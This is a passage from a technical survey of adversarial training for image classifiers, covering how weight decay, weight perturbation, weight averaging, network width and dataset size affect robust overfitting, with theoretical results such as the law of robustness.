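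They then trained Wide ResNets with each value for 110 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, for 34-layer networks with width factors of 10 and 20.

| Method | Weight decay | Clean, width 10 | AutoAttack, width 10 | Clean, width 20 | AutoAttack, width 20 |
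|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 46.43 | 86.21 | 47.58 |
| PGD training | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 86.73 | 49.03 |
| PGD training | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 86.97 | 53.26 |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50 | 50.94 | 84.50 | 51.18 |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04 | 53.83 | 85.87 | 54.22 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the robust accuracy of the width 10 network by 5.8 points under AutoAttack and by 7.2 points under PGD. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would see almost no reason to prefer either value.

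These results all come from best checkpoints, so the benefit is not just a smaller fall in robustness at the end of training. Networks with weaker weight decay learned faster at first but also overfitted earlier, as one would expect if weak decay acts like a low learning rate. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate earlier, before the networks had begun to overfit. They also plotted slices through the decision boundary and found that it lay further from the images when the weight decay was 0.0005.

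Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training, but unequal weight decay had hidden a smaller, real advantage. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES. However, they used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the public TRADES code used 0.0002. When the two methods have the same weight decay, TRADES is ahead by 1.0 to 2.2 points under AutoAttack in the table.

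The best weight decay also depends on the rest of the training setup. At 0.0005, the activation functions ELU and tanh, which can return negative values, gave much worse results than ReLU, and Pang and colleagues had to reduce the weight decay to 0.00005. In two faster forms of adversarial training that ran for only 15 and 24 epochs, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by just 1.1 and 1.4 points.

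### Where training fails

More recently, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) swept weight decay over the range just above the usual values in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*. They used VGG networks, which stack convolutional layers without the shortcuts of a ResNet. They trained with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested with 40-step PGD.

At the usual weight decay of 0.0005, VGG-19 overfitted severely. Its robust error was 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images. Removing weight decay widened the gap between training and test error in both networks compared, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

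They then raised the weight decay in steps from 0.001 to 0.009, with these results:

- At 0.001, the network still fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly, and the gap was large.
- Between 0.003 and 0.007, the gap was much narrower, but training error kept rising.
- From 0.006 upwards, the network misclassified more than 5% of the attacked training images.
- At 0.009, training and test error were both 90%, the error of a network that puts every image in the same class.

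With weight decay at 0.01, training failed completely. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure in networks that were too small. If the weight decay penalty on a better classifier outweighs its reduction in training loss, training produces a network that makes the same prediction for every input.

Xiao and colleagues describe the narrower gap at intermediate settings as improved generalisation. But they also report that a weight decay of 0.0005, which is below every value in the sweep, gave the best robust accuracy. So the network became no more robust on new images as the gap closed. The gap was smallest at 0.009, where both errors were the same.

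Their explanation, which they offer only as a hypothesis, is that a network needs large weights to fit attacked images. Adversarially trained networks had larger weights than normally trained ones at every setting. They measured overall weight size by multiplying the norms of all the layers. The smallest value for an adversarially trained network in the sweep was 6.0 × 10¹², more than three times the 1.9 × 10¹² of a normally trained network. If they are right, no strength of weight decay can give both a close fit to the attacked images and small weights.

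The weight decay at which training fails varies between experiments. The VGG networks failed at 0.01, but Rice and colleagues still saw overfitting at values several times higher, which means their networks were training successfully. The architectures differ, and Rice and colleagues did not apply the penalty to biases or batch normalisation parameters. A value of λ from one paper is therefore only a rough guide for another.

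### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed λ has to suit the whole run, although the gradients change a lot as training proceeds. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) first confirmed the problem on a WRN-28-10. With a small λ, robust accuracy on held-out images fell late in training. A large λ prevented this but kept the loss on the training images high. Even with the best fixed value they found, 0.00089, the loss on attacked held-out images rose towards the end.

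Their remedy is to fix the strength of weight decay relative to the gradient instead of fixing λ itself. In each training step, the loss moves the weights by a distance of η‖∇*L*‖ and weight decay moves them by ηλ‖*w*‖. The method recalculates λ at every step to hold the ratio of ηλ‖*w*‖ to η‖∇*L*‖ at a chosen value *r*:

$$\lambda_t = r\,\frac{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

If *r* is 0.022, the gradient has length 0.5 and the weights have length 10, then λ is 0.022 × 0.5/10 = 0.0011. If the gradient triples in length, λ rises to 0.0033. If the weights instead shrink to half their length, λ doubles to 0.0022. To steady the value, the algorithm averages each new λ with earlier ones, giving the new one a weight of 90%. The method needs almost no extra computation, because training already calculates the gradient.

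The table compares the best fixed λ with the best ratio on three datasets. The CIFAR networks are WRN-28-10s and the SVHN network is a ResNet-18. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Weight decay | Weight norm | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fixed | 35.58 | 84.31 | 45.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | adaptive | 7.11 | 87.08 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | fixed | 51.32 | 60.15 | 22.53 |
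| CIFAR-100 | adaptive | 13.41 | 61.39 | 27.15 |
| SVHN | fixed | 102.11 | 92.04 | 44.16 |
| SVHN | adaptive | 5.39 | 93.04 | 47.10 |

On CIFAR-10, adaptive weight decay gave 4.8 points higher robust accuracy and 2.8 points higher clean accuracy than fixed weight decay, and the final weight norm was a fifth as large. Ghiasi and colleagues used held-out images to select the best checkpoint for both methods, so the gain is in addition to that from early stopping. They also tried up to twice as many values for the fixed λ as for the adaptive method's ratio.

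However, the baseline was low. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 50.8% with plain PGD training, early stopping and a fixed weight decay, slightly more than Ghiasi and colleagues' network reached with adaptive weight decay. Ghiasi and colleagues trained with a weaker seven-step attack, held back a tenth of the images and used a cosine learning-rate schedule. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, a cosine schedule produced a worse best checkpoint than an abrupt cut in the learning rate. Adaptive weight decay clearly improved Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe, but it would probably not add nearly 5 points to a stronger one.

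The small weight norm is also less informative than it looks, because dividing the weights by five in a layer followed by batch normalisation does not change the predictions. Ghiasi and colleagues note that the adaptive network reaches a lower value of the fixed-decay objective, the training loss plus the penalty, than the fixed-decay network does (0.08 compared with 0.58). But the penalty makes up 0.56 of the fixed-decay network's total, where the weight norm is 35.58, and only 0.02 of the adaptive network's, where it is 7.11. That leaves a training loss of about 0.02 for the fixed-decay network and 0.06 for the adaptive one, so both fitted the training images very closely, and the adaptive network did not fit them better.

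A more likely reason for the improvement is the effective learning rate. When the ratio between the two parts of the step is constant, the same balance as before gives a relative step that depends on *r* and not on η. When the schedule lowers the learning rate, the weights shrink, and the relative step stays high as long as they shrink fast enough. This would explain the very small weights and the lower sensitivity to the choice of learning rate that Ghiasi and colleagues report. They did not measure the relative step, so the explanation remains untested.

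### Perturbing the weights

Instead of making the weights small, one can require the network to keep working when they change slightly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* treats the weights as adversarial training treats the images:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|} \rho(w+v)$$

Here ρ is the average loss on attacked training images, *v* is a shift in the weights, and γ limits the shift in each layer *l* to a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. If γ were 0.01, for example, a layer whose weights have norm 20 could shift by up to 0.2. Because the limit is relative, scaling up the weights does not weaken it, whereas any rescaling changes a penalty on their absolute size.

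Each training step has four parts:

1. Attack the images with PGD as usual.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. One gradient step is enough.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

The idea came from measuring how quickly the loss rises when the weights move in a random direction. In plain PGD training of a ResNet-18, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. Until then, the loss was nearly flat around the current weights and the robust generalisation gap was small. Afterwards the loss became steeper as the gap widened, and by epoch 200 robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. TRADES, early stopping and extra unlabelled images each gave a flatter loss and a smaller gap than plain training.

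Flatness predicted the gap between robust training and test accuracy, but not robust test accuracy itself. The network trained with early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but it was not the most robust on test images because its robust accuracy on the training images was only 60%. Weight perturbation is meant to keep the loss flat while training continues and the fit improves.

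Yu and colleagues' version chooses the shift using only the images with small losses, and it almost removed the drop on a ResNet-18. The best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly higher than the much larger WRN-28-10 with adaptive weight decay.

Weight perturbation can also be too strong. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) trained ResNet-18s with eight perturbation sizes, from zero to eight times a reference size. Small perturbations improved the best robust accuracy, but large ones reduced it significantly. The paper's explanation is that the network must use capacity to withstand changes to its weights, which leaves less to withstand changes to the images.

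In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) treat the weights as random variables and penalise the correlations between them, which they estimate from correlations between the outputs of the network's units. They report better robustness both with the penalty alone and when they add it to other forms of adversarial training.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging does not change training at all. After each step, it only updates the running average that is later used for testing:

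$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w$$

The value of τ determines how far back the average reaches. With τ = 0.999 and 391 steps per epoch, weights from ten or more epochs ago make up only about 2% of the average. Robust overfitting develops over many tens of epochs, so averaging alone was not enough in Rebuffi and colleagues' runs.

Averaging is more effective against catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that moving from the weights just before the collapse to those just after it hardly changed the training loss, so training did not push the weights back. The averaged weights did not drift in this way and stayed robust throughout.

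Pan combined the average with a one-step method designed to keep it within the robust region, and no run suffered catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the method also beat a multi-step reference under AutoAttack with roughly half the computation. This success does not carry over to PGD training, where robustness on new images declines gradually while the loss on the training images falls considerably.

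### Weight decay together with width or data

Wu and colleagues found that networks need a stronger robustness penalty as they get wider, so wider networks might also need stronger weight decay. The only experiment here that varies both weight decay and width is Pang and colleagues' comparison of width factors 10 and 20. With PGD training, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack at width 10 and 4.2 at width 20. With TRADES, it added 2.9 points at width 10 and 3.0 at width 20.

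They also ran TRADES with a different batch normalisation setting during the attack, and the difference was larger. At a weight decay of 0.0002, doubling the width lowered robust accuracy from 51.5% to 50.6%, but at 0.0005 it raised it from 53.8% to 54.4%. Weak weight decay may therefore hide the benefit of width, much as a weak robustness penalty does.

With PGD training, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved robust accuracy by almost the same amount at both widths, 5.8 and 5.7 points. Both widths did best at the largest value tested, so it is unclear from these results whether the best weight decay rises with width. The results also cover only the best checkpoints, so they don't measure how weight decay affects the gap or the drop at different widths. In every case, though, doubling the width improved robust accuracy less than raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005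 did.

No experiment discussed here varies weight decay together with the number of training images. The closest evidence comes from Ghiasi and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 on both SVHN and Flowers, a far smaller collection of photographs. The best fixed weight decay was 0.0000005 on SVHN and 0.005 on Flowers. One would expect the smaller dataset to need more weight decay if weight decay mainly prevents memorisation, which is easier with few images, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

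Training on CIFAR-10 subsets of several sizes, with several strengths of weight decay for each, would separate the effect of training set size from other factors. In practice, researchers have tended not to change the weight decay. Pang and colleagues' survey lists 0.0005 both for Rice and colleagues, who used 50,000 images in their main experiments, and for Carmon and colleagues, who used 550,000.

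## What solvable models and bounds say about width and data

Experiments can test only a few combinations of width, training set size and weight decay. In a simple enough model, researchers can calculate robust test error for every combination, and for real networks they can at least prove bounds on it. The results look contradictory, because some papers conclude that extra parameters harm robustness and others conclude that robustness requires more parameters than most networks have.

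### A network with random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated the effect of width in a two-layer network whose first layer never learns. For an input *x*, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \theta_\ell\, \sigma(\langle w_\ell, x\rangle)$$

Each *w* is a fixed random direction, so each unit computes a random feature of the input. Training adjusts only the weights θ. The activation σ is ReLU, shifted down so that its average output is zero. Since every unit has one trainable weight, *N* is both the width and the number of parameters.

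Each of the *n* training examples has *d* standard normal inputs. The target is the sum of a linear function of these inputs, which has variance 1, and noise of variance τ². The attacker can move each example's input vector by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and training minimises the average squared error on the attacked examples. Robust error here is therefore the average squared error under attack, not the share of misclassified images.

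They let *N*, *n* and *d* grow without limit while their ratios stay fixed. If *n* grew alone, the network would eventually have unlimited data for its size, and overfitting would vanish. With fixed ratios, the problem stays equally hard while chance fluctuations average out, so robust error converges to a single number. It depends only on the ratios, the noise and the budget, and a computer can find it quickly by solving an optimisation problem in five variables. Simulations with only 100 inputs and 300 examples already match it closely.

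The proof relies on a simplification. In this limit, an attack adds ε*s* to the size of every error, where *s* is the steepness of the network, which is nearly the same at almost all examples. If *R* is the clean squared error, robust error is the average of (|error| + ε*s*)², or

$$R + \epsilon^2 s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\, s\sqrt{R}$$

Extra units can reduce *R*, but with diminishing returns. By the theorem's formulas, a network with as many units as inputs misses 45% of the variance of the linear signal even with the best possible weights. With three units per input it misses 14%, with ten 4%, and with a hundred 0.4%. Beyond that point, extra units mostly add ways to fit the noise in the training examples.

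### When extra units raise robust error

Without an attack, the model shows ordinary double descent. Test error peaks where the number of units equals the number of examples and is lowest at unlimited width. As the attack budget grows, the peak moves to larger widths. The shifted peak resembles the bump that Rice and colleagues found at a width where a network can fit nearly all the clean images but not the attacked ones.

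The best width also changes. With three examples per input, no noise and budgets up to 0.5, robust error is lowest at a width somewhat above *N* = *n* and rises at larger widths. With noise of variance 0.5, the same happens at budgets up to 0.05.

More data can make the best network smaller relative to the training set. At a budget of 0.1 and one of the noise levels, the best width is below *N* = *n* once there are ten or more examples per input. In another case, with 100 or 1,000 examples per input, robust error rises with *N*/*n* over the whole range that Hassani and Javanmard plot. With 100 examples per input, even a network with *N* = *n*/10 has ten units per input and can express 96% of the signal, which makes the rise less surprising.

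At budgets of 1 or more, robust error rises, peaks and falls, but it always stays above the error of a model that answers zero to everything. We can learn little about width from these curves, because at such budgets a model gains hardly anything by learning the true function. Suppose a model outputs exactly *c* times the true function. Its steepness is then *c* and its clean error is (1 − *c*)² + τ². With a noise variance τ² of 0.5 and a budget of 1, the formula above gives a robust error of 2.63 for *c* = 1 and 1.50 for *c* = 0, and no value of *c* brings it below 1.499. Against Min and colleagues' strong attacker, the classifier likewise could do no better than ignore its input.

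At a budget of 0.5 without noise, by contrast, the true function has a robust error of 0.25 and the zero model has 1. Extra width does harm robustness at such budgets, but this result is for a network with fixed features, trained to the minimum without any penalty on its weights. The calculation therefore gives only a final robust test error, with no best checkpoint from which to measure a drop.

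### A ridge penalty helps even without noise

A penalty on the weights can undo some of this harm. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved this for linear regression with more input features than training examples. In this setting, many choices of weights fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest norm. They compared this minimum-norm solution with ridge regression, which, like weight decay, adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss.

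Training used clean examples, because adversarial training would have prevented an exact fit in regression. At test time, the attacker could move an input only in directions that leave the correct answer unchanged.

The learned weights can be wrong in two ways. They can be too small along the true direction (the parallel error, *p*), or they can point partly in irrelevant directions (the orthogonal error, *o*). Clean error is *p*² + *o*², so both count equally. This attacker can exploit only the irrelevant directions, so robust error has the same form as in the random-features model, with *o* as the steepness:

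$$p^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,o^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\,o^2\,(p^2+o^2)}$$

The table applies their theorem at a budget of 0.4, without noise. The non-zero penalties are close to the best values.

| Inputs per example | Penalty λ | *p*² | *o*² | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
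| 4 | 4 | 0.779 | 0.045 | 0.825 | 0.955 |

In both cases, the penalty makes the model worse on clean inputs and better under attack. Clean error rises because the parallel error grows by more than the orthogonal error shrinks, but the orthogonal error counts for more under attack because the attacker can exploit it. With four inputs per example, the exact fit does worse under attack than always predicting zero (an error of 1), and the best penalty is much larger than with two inputs per example. Wu and colleagues similarly found that wider networks need a stronger robustness penalty, although adding an input in linear regression changes the data as well as the number of parameters.

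Donhauser and colleagues also trained logistic regression adversarially on 1,000 correctly labeled examples with 8,000 input features each. A ridge penalty and early stopping each gave lower clean and robust error than training to completion. This is closer to robust overfitting in image networks, since the model fits attacked examples and gets worse if training continues.

So robust overfitting can occur even when the dataset has no wrong labels. But the experiment does not rule out the kind of label noise that *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* describes, because the training attack could push an example across the true boundary without changing its label.

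### Exact fits to noisy data

When the data do contain noise, fitting them exactly can harm robustness far more. Peng and Yang (2026) prove this in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* for every method whose fitted function passes through, or very close to, all of its noisy training points. On clean test inputs, such a method can be as good as any other, because the function can follow a smooth estimate almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at each training point, which a new input will almost never hit.

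However, an attacker can move a nearby input onto the spike. With *n* training points in *d* dimensions and an attack radius *r*, roughly *nr*<sup>*d*</sup> training points are within the attacker's reach. When this quantity is small, the extra error is of the same order. Adding data adds spikes, so robust error can increase with the size of the training set. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

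In a simulation with one input and 80 examples, an ordinary smooth estimate had a median error of 0.072 without an attack, and an exact fit designed to do well on clean data had 0.093. With an attack radius of 0.05, the error rose to 0.158 for the smooth estimate and 0.827 for the exact fit.

Peng and Yang conclude that large networks that fit their training data are fundamentally unable to resist attacks. The theorem gives little support for this conclusion when the data are images. With *n* = 50,000 images and a budget of *r* = 8/255, or 0.031, *nr*<sup>*d*</sup> is practically zero for *d* = 3,072. Even if images really varied in only 20 dimensions, it would be below 10⁻²⁵. Attacked test images in CIFAR-10 do not land on training images, so any harm from memorising must arise in some other way. Peng and Yang themselves note that a higher dimension can reduce the damage because the points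 lie further apart.

### A bound for deep networks

Theorists cannot derive exact formulas for deep networks, so they look for an upper bound on the robust generalisation gap. They often use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of some network in a given class can follow random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the training examples. A class that can follow random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training set. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is, with high probability, at most twice this complexity plus a term that shrinks as 1/√*n*.

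For the robust gap, the losses must be measured under attack, but each network has its own worst-case version of each image, so two networks no longer receive the same inputs. Xiao and colleagues found a way around this problem.

Suppose network A has a worst-case loss of 3 on some image, reached at the perturbed version *a*, and network B has a worst-case loss of 2. B's loss at *a* is at most 2, so the two networks' losses differ there by at least 1. In general, a difference in worst-case losses is never larger than the difference in ordinary losses at one suitable perturbed image. In the proof, one can therefore count the essentially different networks in the class much as one would without an attack.

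For fully connected networks with *l* layers of width *h*, the result is

$$\text{complexity} \le O\!\left(\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\,\sqrt{l\log l}\;\prod_{j} M_j}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where *B* limits the size of the inputs and *M*<sub>*j*</sub> limits the norm of the weights in layer *j*. If the norms stay fixed, doubling the width doubles the bound, and using four times as many images halves it. The width comes from counting weights. A layer has about *h*² of them, and the bound contains the square root.

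However, holding the norms fixed is a strong condition. With the usual random initialisation, a layer's norm grows as the square root of its width, so doubling the width of a ten-layer network multiplies the product of norms by about 32 before training starts. To have the same norms as a narrow network, a wide one needs much smaller individual weights.

### The VGG-19 gaps

Xiao and colleagues compared the bound with the gaps they measured for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Errors are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

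| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The gap of zero comes from a network that fails on every attacked image. The robust gap after adversarial training (58.90 points) is more than five times the clean gap after ordinary training (10.45 points). Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the larger weights of adversarially trained networks, and the further increase to 58.90 to the factors that an attack adds to the bound.

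The sizes of the bounds do not support the second part of this explanation. For a network with 19 layers and a width of 512, the bound for attacked images is roughly 900 times the best comparable bound for clean images, while the measured gaps differ by a factor of 2.2. Almost all of the factor of 900 comes from the width *h*, which does not appear in the bound for clean images because that bound is proved by a different method. The attack budget adds only about 3%, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

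For these networks, the bound exceeds a billion. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed 1, and the bound rules out no possible gap. Doubling the width would raise the bound to two billion, which rules out none either. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so reducing it from a billion to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many images.

A bound that is far too large could still have the right shape, but here even that is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the complexity can be at least of order

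$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\prod_j M_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This lower bound depends on the data and the norms in the same way, but it does not include the width. The true complexity could therefore grow in proportion to width or not depend on it at all. Even a lower bound that grew with width would describe the whole class of networks at its most flexible, and the network that training finds may be very different.

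### Why the gap can grow with training time

None of these results involves the number of training steps, so they cannot explain why performance falls between the best checkpoint and the last. Stability theory, which does account for the number of steps, compares two training runs that are identical except for one training example. If the final networks are almost the same, no single example has much influence, and the gap between training and test loss must be small.

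In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss, the runs move apart only when they draw the example that differs, which happens in one step out of *n* on average. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, showed what changes under attack. The two networks now train on different perturbed versions even of the images they share, so every step can push them apart. If step *t* has size α<sub>*t*</sub>, the expected gap in loss is at most

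$$L\left(2L_z\,\epsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Here *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and *L*<sub>*z*</sub> limits how fast the gradient changes with the image. The ε term has the same source as the abrupt gradient changes that Dong and colleagues blamed for the failure of PGD training on random labels.

In the same theory, the remaining training error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T* while the gap grows in proportion to *T*, so their sum is lowest at an intermediate number of steps, which explains why early stopping helps. The 2022 paper also proves a lower bound, of order ε√*T*, on how far apart the weights of two such runs can drift.

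*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the upper bound to several computers that train together and exchange weights. In its experiments, ten computers each trained a logistic regression model on ten examples, and the robust gap increased with both the budget and the number of steps.

The details of the bound fit image networks less well. In Rice and colleagues' schedule, the 100 epochs before the first learning rate cut contribute 95% of the sum of step sizes. Yet robust test error started to rise only after that cut, when the bound was almost flat. The proof also assumes a convex loss, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights.

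The predicted effect of data does not match the measurements either. The term with ε does not shrink as *n* grows. With *L* and *L*<sub>*z*</sub> both equal to 1, a budget of 0.03 and 50,000 images, the bracket is 0.06004, and doubling the number of images reduces it only to 0.06002. Yet in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, adding enough generated images removed the drop with the same budget and length of training. This is consistent with an upper bound, but the ε term, which dominates the bound, cannot be a good estimate of the actual gap. Width affects the bound only through *L* and *L*<sub>*z*</sub>, so predicting its effect requires knowing how they change with width.

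### The law of robustness

The strongest theoretical argument in favour of large networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider any model with *p* parameters that fits *n* noisy examples of dimension *d* more closely than the noise should allow. Its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change, must then be at least of order

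$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

For random labels of +1 and −1, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, chosen before seeing the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, such as a Gaussian, almost all of its values lie close to their average. This property is called isoperimetry.
2. The function therefore cannot output both +1 and −1 often. For at least one of them, the probability is at most about *e*<sup>−*d*/*L*²</sup>.
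3. The chance that it matches all *n* labels is at most about *e*<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>.
4. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*<sup>*p*</sup> essentially different functions. If *L* is well below √(*nd*/*p*), it is very unlikely that any of them fits.

A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of around 1, thus requires about *nd* parameters. For raw CIFAR-10 images, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This requirement can't be lowered much, because *n*(*d* + 1) parameters are enough to store every example and place a smooth bump of the right height on each. The formula has the same form as Liu and colleagues' bound for hard examples, so here too, doubling the width below the threshold halves the minimum steepness.

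By this formula, a WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million parameters, must have a constant of at least about 2, while a WRN-34-20, with 186 million, is past the threshold. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and it measures distance in the Euclidean norm instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

The dimension is also uncertain, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had the same number, the threshold would be 2 million parameters, and even a ResNet-18 has more than that.

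They compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, and called the comparison highly speculative. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they predicted that a robust network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

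### How much depends on the distribution

The threshold also depends on how strongly the values of smooth functions concentrate. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces Gaussian-like concentration with a weaker, exponential kind. The original law still holds if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, that limit is about 3 million parameters, and most networks in this field have more. Above the limit, the guaranteed steepness is lower, and Peter shows that this guarantee cannot be improved for some distributions and extremely large models.

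*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption. One of its bounds still depends on the number of parameters but no longer on the dimension. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and uses the raw dimension of 3,072.

| Assumption about the images | Guaranteed steepness | Parameters for a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-like concentration | √(*nd*/*p*) | 154 million |
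| Exponential concentration, large models | *n*√*d*/*p* | 2.8 million |
| Any bounded distribution | √(*n*/*p*) | 50,000 |

The figure of about 150 million is therefore a consequence of the strongest assumption, and nobody knows which row describes photographs best.

Having enough parameters does not make a network smooth either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that random-features models stay sensitive to small changes at every size. Some models that approximate very wide networks do become robust once they have about *nd* parameters. The law gives the lowest steepness possible at a given size, and the architecture and training determine whether a network gets near it.

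The law also does not apply to models that do not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping prevents such fitting if it ends training when the loss reaches the noise level, and they cite Rice and colleagues' results as support.

### Smooth fits still have a gap

The law concerns training error and steepness, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection with robust generalisation as an open problem. *Does Order Matter*, published in February 2026, provides part of the connection. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, *R̂* the squared error on clean training examples and ρ the attack radius. For a model with Lipschitz constant *L*, the robust generalisation gap is at least

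$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

This is because no model can have a test error below σ², but a model that has fitted the noise has a training error below that. If the model is also smooth, an attack cannot raise its training error by much.

With σ² = 0.25, *R̂* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, a model with *L* = 1 has a gap of at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. With *L* = 4, the lower bound on the gap is zero. The smoother model has the larger guaranteed gap because attacks raise its training error less, and its robust test error may still be lower. So even a network large enough to fit noisy data smoothly would have a robust generalisation gap.

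The paper also derives a minimum steepness of order *n*<sup>1/*d*</sup> from the complexity of robust losses, the same order as an earlier result without attacks. For CIFAR-10, *n*<sup>1/*d*</sup> is 1.004 when *d* is the raw input dimension, so the bound barely constrains steepness. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. It does depend on the attack radius when the analysis is restricted to functions with small robust loss.

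### Overfitted networks that resist attacks

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many classification networks fit every attacked training example and still do well on attacked test examples. The result requires high-quality labels, a small attack budget, and two classes far enough apart that no attack can move an example from one to the other. They cite a separation of 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where the usual attack budget is 0.031 on the same scale.

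If the function to be learned is smooth enough, the number of parameters only has to be proportional to the number of examples. Otherwise, the number of parameters may have to grow exponentially with the dimension.

Shi and colleagues construct their networks using knowledge of the true distribution, which no training algorithm has. Their proof shows that robust overfitting is avoidable in principle, but not whether gradient descent would find one of these networks. They also prove that a "robust generalization gap" is inevitable, but they use the term for the difference between clean and robust performance, not between performance on training and test images.

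### Which claims conflict

Shi and colleagues' theorem requires about *n* parameters and Bubeck and Sellke's about *nd*, but the two are compatible. Bubeck and Sellke's law allows a network with *n* parameters to fit noisy data if its Lipschitz constant is around √*d*, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues' theorem assumes correct labels and does not require a small Lipschitz constant everywhere. It also differs from Peng and Yang's result, in which spikes exist only because noise makes the training values wrong.

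Extra parameters raise robust error in the random-features result but permit smoothness under the law of robustness, so these two seem harder to reconcile. The law applies only to models that fit noisy data closely, though, and Hassani and Javanmard point out that a small model that does not fit its data perfectly can also have a small Lipschitz constant. Their networks, which use fixed random features, also belong to the family that Bombari and colleagues found to be sensitive at every size, so they do not gain the smoothness that the law would allow a wide network.

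Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on the gap rises with width, while the lower bound on steepness falls. Both can be correct because they bound different quantities, and neither determines robust test error. The results on training set size can also both be correct. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, more examples improve robustness because the learner averages out the noise, whereas more examples make Peng and Yang's estimators worse because they must reproduce the noise.

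The conflicts are between the general conclusions that people draw from these theorems. If both are meant to cover image classifiers, Peng and Yang's claim that networks which fit their data cannot be robust contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that robust overfitting is avoidable. Likewise, if extra parameters hurt adversarially trained image networks in general, as the random-features model suggests, then the largest networks should not be the most robust.

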